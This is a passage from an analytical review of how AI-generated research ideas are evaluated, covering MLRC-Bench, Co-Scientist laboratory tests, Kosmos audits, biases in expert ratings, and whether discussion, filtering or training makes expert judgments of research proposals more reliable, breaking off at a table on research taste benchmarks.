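The correlation of −0.06 between novelty and performance that Zhang and colleagues cite in their survey is evidence about OpenAI's o1 model as a judge, not about experts, who gave none of the ratings. It comes from *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents invented and programmed methods for seven machine-learning competitions. The o1 model then explained the idea behind each method and scored it from 1 to 5 for innovativeness, among other qualities. The −0.06 is the correlation between o1's innovativeness scores and the methods' results.

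The test was difficult even for o1. The best agent closed an average of only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry across the seven competitions. When most methods hardly work, there are few successes for ratings to predict.

*MLRC-Bench* also gives a reason for caution about execution studies in general. In one experiment, an agent built on GPT-4o received ideas from published papers and top competition entries, which had already worked for people. It closed 3.5% of the gap with these ideas and 5.4% without them, although in a separate analysis human ideas did raise the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. If a proven idea can fail because the agent is not good enough, the same agent's failure with an untested idea is weak evidence against the idea.

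### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

In biology, an experiment can show whether a hypothesis holds without further expert ratings. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system using both expert ratings and laboratory experiments.

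Biomedical experts ranked the answers of four AI systems to 11 problems that the experts had set. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5. A system ranked at random would do at least this well about 39% of the time, so the ranking alone is hardly evidence of a preference. The experts also gave Co-Scientist the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

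The laboratory results are more impressive.

| What Co-Scientist proposed | How people chose what to test | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | Oncologists picked from its top 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia | Experts reviewed its ranked list and selected the top three | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Experts selected three top-ranked targets | 3 | 2 |

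For the leukaemia drugs, "worked" means the drug inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. For liver fibrosis, it means a drug aimed at the target reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. Both are early steps. One of the three successful leukaemia drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, although Co-Scientist proposed it for patients at an earlier stage.

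KIRA6, the one success among the new leukaemia drugs, also had mixed results. In one type of leukaemia cell, it worked at about an eighteenth of the dose needed to affect the non-leukaemia comparison cells. In two of the other three types, it worked only at a higher dose than the comparison cells needed. A useful drug has to harm the cancer at doses that spare other cells, so KIRA6 looks promising for one kind of leukaemia at most.

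These experiments show that Co-Scientist can produce hypotheses that hold up in a first test. They cannot show that its rankings, or the experts' choices, pick out the better hypotheses, because nobody tested the ones that ranked low or that the experts passed over. Many drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish. The ranking and the oncologists added a great deal if only one in a hundred of the 2,300 drugs on the list would have done so, but nothing if three in five would have. Three successes out of five is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

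The system's contribution also cannot be separated from the experts'. The oncologists picked drugs partly because earlier laboratory evidence suggested they were relevant to the disease, so they might have found the three successful ones without the ranking. A proper test would mix drugs from the top and bottom of the ranking with some that experts had rejected, without telling the laboratory which were which. It would need about 40 drugs in each group to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 30%.

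Gottweis and colleagues also asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched an answer that a research group had already found but had not published. The result is striking, but we would need results from many such questions, including ones where the system's top answer turned out to be wrong, to know how far its ranking can be trusted.

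### Kosmos

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, reads papers and analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, then writes reports on its findings. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports, rather than saying which ones they liked. They tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on.

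| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate at interpretation, the part closest to research taste, where 11 of 19 statements (57.9%) were accurate, though that sample is small. The audit also does not show whether the accurate statements were worth making. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this and add that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

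Kosmos's developers relied on academic groups that had collaborated with them to judge the value of its findings. These groups estimated that a single run did work that would have taken them 6.1 months on average, and they rated the valuable findings as moderately to completely novel. The groups knew that the findings came from Kosmos, and the developers did not compare them with findings from people or another system.

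Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested three hypotheses about radiation biology that Kosmos produced. They checked whether the genes Kosmos picked did better than randomly chosen genes, and reached a different verdict on each hypothesis.

A hypothesis generated by Kosmos failed when it was tested. The hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The correlation was −0.40, opposite to the predicted direction, and about 76% of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong in either direction. But the test included only four types of cell. With so few data points, even a perfect rank correlation would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so the data could hardly have supported the hypothesis even if it were true.

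Kosmos proposed that two genes would predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation, and one of them did. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 types of cell, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. The other gene, OGT, did no better than many random genes.

**The result was unclear** for a set of 12 genes meant to predict the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy. The set ranked 248 patients by risk better than about 98% of random gene sets did. But when the sets were judged by the size of the difference in risk, about 37% of the random ones did at least as well.

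Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same public datasets that Kosmos had already analysed, so the success is weaker evidence than it looks. If the dataset covers 20,000 genes, about 80 would have a correlation as strong as CDO1's. A system that searches the data for strong correlations will find some of these, and anyone who checks the same data will find them again. The hypothesis about CDO1 still needs to be tested on cells whose data Kosmos has not analysed.

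## What are experts responding to when they rate an AI's hypothesis?

Experts rate a hypothesis partly on how likely it is to be true, but also on how closely it resembles their own work, how exciting it would be if it worked, and whether they know of similar earlier research. If any of these other factors leads most experts to favour AI ideas, it could help explain why those ideas' scores fell so far after researchers carried them out.

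### Resemblance to the rater's own work

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which scientists rated AI hypotheses derived from their own preprints. (The 25,139 evaluations cited earlier from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* come from the same survey.) Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each one, a language model summarised the research puzzle and its background and, separately, the preprint's hypotheses. Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle that gave those hypotheses away. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone, and an author of the preprint received five chosen to differ from one another as much as possible.

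The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those gave usable ratings.

The survey described each hypothesis as AI-generated, so these raters were not blinded. They also read a summary of their own hypotheses before they saw the AI's. Some scientists evidently had strong feelings about AI, since early invitations drew inappropriate messages from some and praise and offers to collaborate from others. Because all five hypotheses carried the same label, such feelings can't easily explain why a scientist preferred one to another, but they could well explain why scientists' ratings differed.

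The table shows how much each factor changed a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis, with the other factors held constant. Similarity is a computed measure of how close two texts are in meaning, where identical texts score 1.

| Difference | Change in willingness |
|---|---|
| One point more probable | +0.31 |
| One point more feasible | +0.13 |
| One point more novel | +0.12 |
| 0.1 more similar to the scientist's own hypotheses | +0.13 |
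| The most cited scientist in a field instead of the least cited | −0.16 |
| Medicine instead of social science | +0.23 |

Scientists weighted a point of probability about two and a half times as heavily as a point of novelty. Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, and suggest that it is stronger in the life sciences because failed experiments cost more there. But the difference between fields is small, with a point of probability weighted at 0.33 in biology and medicine and 0.27 in social science.

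Bao and colleagues also describe resemblance to the scientist's own ideas as the strongest single influence, but that ranking depends on the units. The coefficient of 1.28 for similarity is per full unit, whereas the 0.31 for probability is per point on a nine-point scale. A hypothesis would have to be about 0.24 units more similar to the scientist's own to gain as much as it would from one extra point of probability.

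Scientists also rated hypotheses like their own as more probable and more feasible, but less novel. In total, a hypothesis that is 0.1 more similar gains about 0.23 points of willingness. Better ratings account for 0.10 of that, and the other 0.13 is a preference that the ratings don't explain.

Some of this may be knowledge instead of bias. The authors have usually tested their own hypothesis, so they know better than most people whether something close to it is true. They also have the skills and equipment to follow it up. It is harder to defend the preference as a judgment of what would make a good *new* paper, since they have already written one on nearly the same idea. (This is compatible with Boudreau and colleagues' finding that reviewers marked down proposals close to their own field. Someone can be strict about their field and still prefer the ideas within it that are most like their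 own.)

More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. This could be because they disliked AI or because they already had more ideas than they could use. The effect comes almost entirely from social science, where the most cited scientists were 0.51 points less willing than the least cited. In the other three fields, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.12 points, and judging by the published standard errors, none of these differences is clearly different from zero. Social scientists gave AI hypotheses lower ratings on all three measures of quality, whatever their seniority.

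All the factors together explain about 40% of the variation in willingness. The rest is taste that the survey did not measure, and noise.

Bao and colleagues' survey included no human hypotheses, so it can't show whether these preferences favour AI or human work. When experts compare AI and human ideas, a preference for familiar work would probably favour the human ones. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, 24 of the 79 reviewers had also written ideas for the study, and reviewers described the human ideas as closer to existing research. However, that closeness would lower the human ideas' novelty scores.

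### Excitement about a result that nobody has yet

Reviewers in the 2024 study seem to have cared little about how easy an idea would be to carry out. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and 0.64 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.10 with feasibility.

Some of the 0.85 correlation comes from how the review form defined its scores. A 6 for excitement meant the idea was exciting enough for a major AI conference to accept, and a 6 overall meant it was just above such a conference's acceptance threshold. The low correlation for feasibility is more informative. Feasibility scores varied about as much as the others, so a lack of variation can't explain it. A better explanation is that a student could finish the average idea within a month or two, and conferences don't give a paper extra credit for being easy to carry out.

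The question experts are asked matters a great deal. Novelty was strongly related to the overall score when Si and colleagues asked reviewers whether a conference would accept an idea, but only weakly related to willingness when Bao and colleagues asked scientists whether they would spend their own time on it. The two studies also used different statistics. A plain correlation between two scores, as in Si and colleagues' study, includes the reviewer's general impression of the idea, which Bao and colleagues' method partly removes. The same experts could therefore prefer AI ideas when asked one question but not the other, even if the ideas were the same.

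Reviewers did consider whether ideas would work, as the 0.64 shows, but some set that question aside when judging an idea's quality. Si and colleagues revisited these comments in their execution study. One reviewer of an AI idea wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and admitted that the outcome was hard to predict. Another considered an AI idea "exciting enough to get published" if the experiments showed a significant improvement. In fairness, the form asked how exciting each idea would be "if executed as a full project".

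A rating that assumes an idea will work ignores how likely it is to work. Suppose one idea would be worth an 8 if it worked but has a 20% chance of working, and another would be worth a 6 and has a 60% chance. Reviewers who assume success will prefer the first idea, although the second is three times as likely to work.

This habit favours any source whose proposals are more ambitious than its results. An AI system can easily propose an ambitious study, such as one with human evaluations. Researchers later replaced the proposed human evaluations in six AI ideas, but in none of the ideas written by people.

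However, excitement raised the AI ideas' overall scores less than one might expect. The AI ideas scored 0.64 points higher than the human ideas on excitement. Given the usual relationship between excitement and overall score, they should have led by about 0.54 points overall, but they led by only 0.17. That shortfall is probably too large to be chance, so reviewers must have marked the AI ideas down for other reasons. The likely reasons appear in the written comments, where reviewers complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets, left out obvious comparisons and made unrealistic assumptions.

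### Novelty and what the rater has read

A reviewer can judge an idea's novelty only against the research they know or can find. Si and colleagues encouraged reviewers to search online, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an existing paper as a reason to doubt an idea's novelty. But a review took only about half an hour, and some earlier work is hard to find in that time, especially if the proposal describes it in different words.

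AI systems are good at putting an idea in different words. Si and colleagues' system wrote a draft called "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", which proposes prompting a language model to imagine that it is several experts in a quantum superposition. Each expert answers the question with a confidence score, and the spread of the scores serves as a measure of uncertainty. Without the physics language, this is a plan to ask for several answers and see how much they differ. Another of the system's drafts, "Quantum Superposition Prompting", was almost similar enough to count as a duplicate under the system's threshold.

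In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-generated research documents, which is a different task from scoring novelty. The experts found, and the original authors confirmed, that 24% of the documents had copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit. Including unconfirmed cases, the figure was 36%. One example that Si and colleagues had published matched a 2023 paper step for step.

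The published version of *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) adds that another 32% of the ideas partly overlapped with earlier research, and that automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching such cases. To check for overlap, Si and colleagues' system compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it could find and dropped any proposal that matched one. This check and a feasibility check together removed only about 1% of the proposals.

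Overlap on this scale could account for much of the AI ideas' 0.8-point lead in novelty. Their average novelty score was 5.64, and a 3 on the form was for ideas with very similar predecessors. If 24% of the AI ideas deserved a 3 but received the average score, the AI average was about 0.6 points too high. If 36% did, it was about 1.0 points too high.

That estimate is close to a worst case, because it assumes that reviewers missed every overlap and that the human ideas had none. Gupta and Pruthi did not include any human-written documents, so nobody knows how many of those the same experts would have flagged. According to Beel (2025), the developers of The AI Scientist, an earlier version of the Sakana AI system described above, replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that are also common among human authors. That may be a fair defence against a charge of misconduct, but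 it doesn't make the ideas new. To find out whether AI proposals repeat earlier work more often than human ones, experts would have to review a mix of both under the same instructions.

Adding more reviewers would not fully solve the problem. A reviewer who misses an earlier paper scores the idea too high. Mistaking a new idea for an old one is presumably rarer, so the errors don't cancel out. It would help more to have one person spend a day searching the literature for each idea and give the results to all the reviewers.

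A high novelty rating is also weak evidence of quality. In *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), automated judges rated GPT-5.5's ideas as highly novel but much lower in quality than other systems' ideas. The paper also cites *HindSight*, a study in which ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. Both studies used automated judges, so the results don't show that experts make the same mistake.

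### Length and style

The AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged 1,186 words and the human ideas averaged 902. If lengths follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI idea would be longer than a randomly chosen human idea about 80% of the time.

Si and colleagues used a language model to give all the ideas the same style. It changed headings, bullet points, punctuation and informal wording. It also removed numbered citations and replaced the names of older Claude and LLaMA models with newer ones, since the citations and older names could have hinted at who wrote an idea. Its instructions ruled out any other changes, including adding or removing details, dropping examples and renaming methods.

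Anything that counts as content therefore survived, including:

- the length of the proposal and the number of steps in it
- how many examples it gave
- the name of the method, such as "Differential Confidence Mapping" (from the AI) or "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge" (from a person).

Judges who tried to identify the AI ideas after this editing did no better than chance. A judge who always picked the longer of two ideas would have been right about 80% of the time, so the judges evidently overlooked length as a clue.

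It is unknown whether the extra 284 words raised the scores. A longer proposal may only look more thorough, or it may be more thorough and deserve some credit. The AI ideas still drew complaints about vagueness despite their length. A simple test would be to cut a random half of the ideas from each source to 900 words and compare their scores with those of the uncut half.

### How the ideas were selected

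The AI ideas that reviewers rated had gone through far more selection than the human ones. The system wrote 4,000 drafts on each of seven topics, of which about 200 per topic were distinct. The 49 AI ideas in the main comparison were roughly the top 3.5% of those 1,400, according to the system's own ranking. Each person submitted one idea, on average from the top 43% of their own.

Selection helps only if the selector can recognise good ideas, and this system was poor at that. Si and colleagues compared its ranking method with reviewers' scores and found that it distinguished the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Selection by a person seems to have mattered more, since the AI ideas Si picked by hand scored about half a point higher overall than those the system chose.

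The human ideas might have done much better with similar selection. If the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, a top-43% idea is about 0.2 standard deviations above that researcher's average, and a top-10% idea is about 1.3 above it. The reliability of 0.21 estimated in the previous section implies that one standard deviation of quality corresponds to about half a point on the overall scale. The researchers' top-10% ideas might therefore have scored about 0.6 points higher than their top-43% ideas, more than three times the AI ideas' overall lead of 0.17. This estimate is rough because people may misjudge where their ideas rank, and it assumes that one researcher's ideas vary in quality as much as the whole set did.

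None of this invalidates the comparison, but it does determine what the comparison shows. A laboratory deciding where to get ideas may not care how many drafts a system discarded, because drafts are easy to produce. It can reasonably compare the system's filtered output with what a researcher can write in ten days. But the comparison does not show that the model's typical idea is better than a researcher's typical idea, or that its best ideas are better than a researcher's best. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison with finished papers, selection favoured the human side instead.

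### Noise, taste and shared bias

These influences distort a comparison in different ways, depending on whether they vary from rater to rater.

| Influence | Kind | Source it probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, attention and other chance differences | Noise | Neither |
| General attitude to AI or to new ideas | Leniency, if raters don't know the source | Neither, if each rater sees both sources |
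| Resemblance to the rater's own work | Personal taste, but shared if all raters come from one school | Human |
| Assuming that the method will work | Shared bias, if one source's ideas fail more often | AI |
| Not knowing the earlier research | Partly noise, but mostly pushes novelty scores up | AI, if its ideas overlap more |
| Length and apparent thoroughness | Shared bias, where the extra text adds nothing | AI |
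| Selection before the rating | A real difference between the sets, not a rating error | AI in the 2024 study |

Most of the influences that raters share probably favour AI ideas. There is good evidence of the overlap with earlier work and the difference in length, but less evidence of how they affect scores. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time in AI and human ideas and measured how the ratings changed.

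A blinded rating can be taken to measure how promising a written proposal looks to a qualified reader who applies the study's criteria and does not know how the work will turn out. Averaging a panel's ratings gives the part of that impression that its members share. Neither the individual ratings nor their average measures the proposal's chance of success. They also don't measure the research taste of the system that produced the proposal, because other people or programs may have selected it.

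This impression probably contains real information. Many of the reviewers' criticisms in the 2024 study were about facts that anyone could check. One reviewer pointed out that an AI proposal treated a dataset as if it contained questions and answers when it did not. Another noticed that a project meant for a laboratory with few graphics processors required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. Reviewers' novelty and feasibility scores were also almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07), which would be unlikely if reviewers had turned one general impression into several numbers. And when Bao and colleagues trained a model on some of their scientists' ratings, the model predicted other scientists' preferences better than chance, so the ratings must have followed some common pattern.

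The ideas that Si picked by hand are perhaps the best evidence. They came from the same system as the AI's own choices and were almost exactly as long, at 1,174 words on average, so neither authorship nor length can explain their higher scores. The difference is roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The reviewers tended to agree with Si's choices without knowing which ideas Si had chosen. But Si works in the same field as they do, so the agreement may partly reflect the field's fashions as well as its standards.

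## Can discussion, training or filtering make expert judgments more reliable?

Discussion and filtering can make experts agree much more often, but no one seems to have shown that they help experts pick research ideas that turn out better. The most detailed evidence comes from *TASTE*, where Baig and colleagues used both to raise agreement from 53% to 77%.

### How Baig and colleagues built *TASTE*

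Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Language models, with some human guidance, cut each set of 80 to three, partly by favouring those most similar to the human proposals. This left 135 proposals across 45 questions.

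Four of the ten researchers scored each set of three proposals. They had 90 minutes for five sets, or about six minutes per proposal. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and rated their confidence on each set as weak, medium or strong.

The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per set, and each researcher revised their own scores. The pairs did not discuss the set with each other, so each could serve as held-out raters for the other. This table shows how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as someone in the other pair, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

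| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Any | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%, a change small enough to be chance. Only the strong-confidence judgments improved, from 59% to 68%, a rise of about one standard error. The 68% is clearly better than guessing, but it is the highest of the six combinations of confidence and stage (before or after discussion), so chance probably inflated it a little.

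There is some evidence that discussion did more than cancel out noise. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged the two partners' first scores, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than before, though that figure comes from only 44 comparisons.

The last filter kept only comparisons in which a researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Within sets, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left fewer than 20 comparisons, too few for a benchmark. Baig and colleagues therefore also paired proposals from different sets that the same researcher had scored. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

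Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so for each proposal Baig and colleagues picked a score at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time on the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. This may be a slight underestimate, because mixing scores from different people adds noise. In their own summary of the work, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals.

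However, the 77% figure is uncertain. Its margin of error would be about nine points in either direction even if the 85 pairs were independent, and they are not, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. When Baig and colleagues varied which pairs they dropped to enforce the ten-appearance limit, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. They also used agreement to justify the filters, which tends to make the final agreement higher than it would be on new data. Agreement was much lower in a further 24 sets, which they generated differently and showed to only four of the researchers. They judged those data to be of lower quality and left them out.

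The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers who took part. One supplied 38 of the 92 labels and the other 27, while four researchers supplied none. A high score on *TASTE* therefore largely reflects agreement with two people. The best model so far matched 60% of the labels.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Anthropic's model Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table lists a possible remedy for each cause.

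| Main cause | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique generalises | 23% | Run the experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Fix the weights in advance |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Read more carefully |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Search the literature first |
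| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Write more clearly |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer its question | 5% | Give clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | – |

More careful reading could remove the misreadings and perhaps some of the confusion, which together make up 23% of the disagreements. If all of these had become agreements, the initial agreement rate of 53% would have risen to about 64%. The real gain would be smaller, because two people who both understand a proposal can still disagree about it.

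Experts can't resolve the two largest causes of disagreement by reading. In one discussion, one researcher defended a proposal as the simple first step that the field needed, while the other found it unoriginal and preferred a riskier one. They understood each other but kept their rankings. A study could force agreement by telling experts how much novelty counts, but the ratings would then depend on the weights the organisers chose.

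The transcripts also don't show when both researchers misread a proposal in the same way, because they then have nothing to argue about.

### What filtering costs

Filtering works largely by removing the hard cases. After discussion, there were 353 within-set comparisons. Requiring strong confidence left 65, and the two-point gap left 19, or about 5%. Such filtering is reasonable for a benchmark, since a question with no agreed answer can't be marked. But a research team rarely needs help choosing between a proposal it would score 4 and one it would score 2, and *TASTE* leaves out the closer, harder choices.

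A bigger problem is that higher agreement need not mean higher accuracy. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of proposals, and someone later carries out every proposal to see which one in each pair works better. In 40 of the pairs, one proposal is visibly more polished, and each rater picks it 90% of the time. Polish is only a weak sign of quality, and the more polished proposal works better in 60% of these pairs, so each rater is right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). In the other 60 pairs, neither proposal stands out and raters agree less often, but each rater, judging independently, is also right 58% of the time.

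| Pairs | Number | Two raters agree | A rater is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal is more polished | 40 | 82% | 58% |
| Neither stands out | 60 | 51% | 58% |
| All | 100 | 64% | 58% |

Raters will probably be more confident about the pairs where one proposal stands out, and score those proposals further apart. A filter on confidence and score gap would then keep the 40 polished pairs and drop the rest. Agreement would rise from 64% to 82%, but accuracy would stay at 58%. Applying the agreement formula from the first section to the filtered pairs would give an accuracy estimate of 90%.

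Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that when people chose between two possible answers, their confidence depended on how widely others shared their answer rather than on whether it was correct. On questions that most people got wrong, they were more confident when they gave the wrong answer. Selecting confident judgments should therefore raise agreement on any kind of question, but it raises accuracy only where the majority tends to be right. Nobody knows whether the majority of AI safety researchers tends to be right about proposals like those in *TASTE*, because no one seems to have carried them out.

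### Discussion in grant panels

Discussion can bring members of a grant panel closer to agreement with each other without bringing them closer to agreement with anyone outside the panel. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) analysed four mock NIH panels, in which a total of 42 experienced reviewers scored overlapping selections from the same 25 applications. Before each panel met, three of its reviewers read each application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). After discussion, the average gap between the highest and lowest of these three scores fell from about 1.9 points to 0.9, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.09 to 0.55.

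Discussion did not bring the panels closer to one another. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = 0.051). Part of that growth is probably an artefact, because each panel discussed only the applications that its own reviewers had placed in the top half, so the panels' first scores for those applications were bound to be fairly similar. The increase is not enough to conclude that discussion drove the panels apart.

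For example, reviewers in two of the panels initially gave one application the same average score, 3. In one panel, all three reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair then remarked that 4 was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed to a 5. In the other panel, the average stayed at 3. The first panel's reviewers now agreed perfectly, but the chair's remark had contributed a lot to that agreement.

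Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) found much the same with real applications. Pier and colleagues report that Fogelholm's team randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland, and that discussion did not make the evaluations more reliable. Reviewers tend to think well of discussion. In a survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, most said it clarified differences of opinion. They may well be right, but a reviewer who has sat on only one panel can't tell whether another panel would have reached the same view.

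Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's judgments with those of another pair rather than with those of their own discussion partner. If they had reported agreement between partners, discussion would probably have looked far more effective than it was.

### Training and feedback

Funders could also try training reviewers before they start. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale. Those who watched it agreed with each other more (an ICC of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the others) and gave the correct score more often (74% of the time, compared with 35%).

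The professors, however, matched numbers to four short descriptions instead of reviewing proposals. The descriptions came word for word from the NIH's own definitions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, and the video had just explained the numbers. The experiment shows that people can learn a scale in 11 minutes and that even experienced reviewers often don't know it, but not that they would agree more about whether a real proposal has a moderate weakness. Sattler and colleagues describe their result as probably a best case, and they scored accuracy separately because reviewers can all agree on the wrong number.

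A trial with real applications found no such benefit. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly assigned reviewers at the Norwegian Foundation Dam to two kinds of feedback. One group received reports comparing their own scores with the whole committee's, both before they began and while they could still change their scores. The other group received a single report with general information about the committee.

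| Average gap between two reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 10 | 2017, before feedback | 2018, after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Individual feedback | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| General information | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Reviewers in both groups agreed with one another slightly more in the second year, and the difference between the groups' improvements was not significant. Because both groups received reports, the trial can't show whether the reports helped or the reviewers just had more experience. With 41 reviewers, it could also have missed a modest effect. On the simpler question of whether an application was eligible, agreement rose only in the group with general information. Hesselberg and colleagues could not explain this and suspect it was due to chance.

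The weak result makes sense. A report on a reviewer's average score can correct leniency, but leniency explained very little of the disagreement in the larger Norwegian study. The reports also contained no guidance on how to interpret a proposal or weigh the criteria.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of review. It includes both of these trials and rates the evidence from the video as very uncertain. The most encouraging result comes from a trial with 418 journal reviewers, in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Because the errors were real, this is a small improvement in accuracy.

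### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Structured elicitation is designed to let experts share information while limiting the pressure to conform. In the Delphi method, used since at least the early 1960s, experts answer a question, receive feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a newer version. Experts research a question, give a private estimate, see everyone's estimates, discuss the reasons for the differences and then give a second private estimate. An organiser averages the final estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that the discussion does not aim for consensus, and that scores stay anonymous so that peer pressure does not distort them.

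Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA. Both have two rounds of individual scores with a discussion in between, but in theirs the partners talked directly and knew whose opinion was whose.

Researchers can measure IDEA's effect on accuracy when the questions have answers they can check. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) describes a test with 14 questions about the near future of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on a particular reef. Researchers later obtained the answers to 13 of them. Of the 76 people who gave first estimates, 58 stayed for the second round. Of those, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of the 44 became more accurate overall.

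The groups improved less than their members did. On the study's measure, the median individual's error was 0.042 in the first round. Averaging the estimates within groups of five to nine people, before any discussion, reduced the error to about 0.032. After discussion, the groups' error was 0.027, so averaging alone accounted for roughly two thirds of the total improvement. When a group's average changed after discussion, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

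Some of the largest individual gains came from fixing simple mistakes. One participant had written 60 for the density of starfish, noticed the error during the discussion and changed it to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. This error resembles the misreadings in *TASTE*, and discussion probably works best on disagreements caused by such mistakes. No group revised its estimates without discussing them, so some people might have caught their mistakes just by looking again.

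The reef study also casts doubt on filtering by confidence. Participants rated their own expertise on each topic, and these ratings had almost no relationship with accuracy. The researchers in *TASTE* likewise rated their confidence once per topic, not for each choice between two proposals. Agreement after discussion was higher when confidence was strong, but the reef results suggest that people's confidence in their knowledge of a topic is a poor guide to their accuracy.

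Forecasts about starfish are very different from judgments about research proposals. Predicting whether a published finding will replicate is more like judging a proposal, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that the protocol has produced accurate predictions of this kind. But those experts could examine a finished study, with its data and methods, whereas someone rating a new idea has only a plan.

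A direct test would be fairly easy to run because the pairs of machine-learning methods that Wen and colleagues gave to their forecasters have known outcomes. A study could have researchers discuss such pairs and revise their predictions, then measure whether agreement and accuracy rise together on the same judgments. No one seems to have done this yet.

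## What does a model's score on a research taste benchmark show?

A score on a research taste benchmark shows how well a model reproduces the benchmark's answer key. Whether that amounts to good taste depends on where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What a high score would show |
|---|---|
| Experts' choices between proposals | The model can predict what those experts like |
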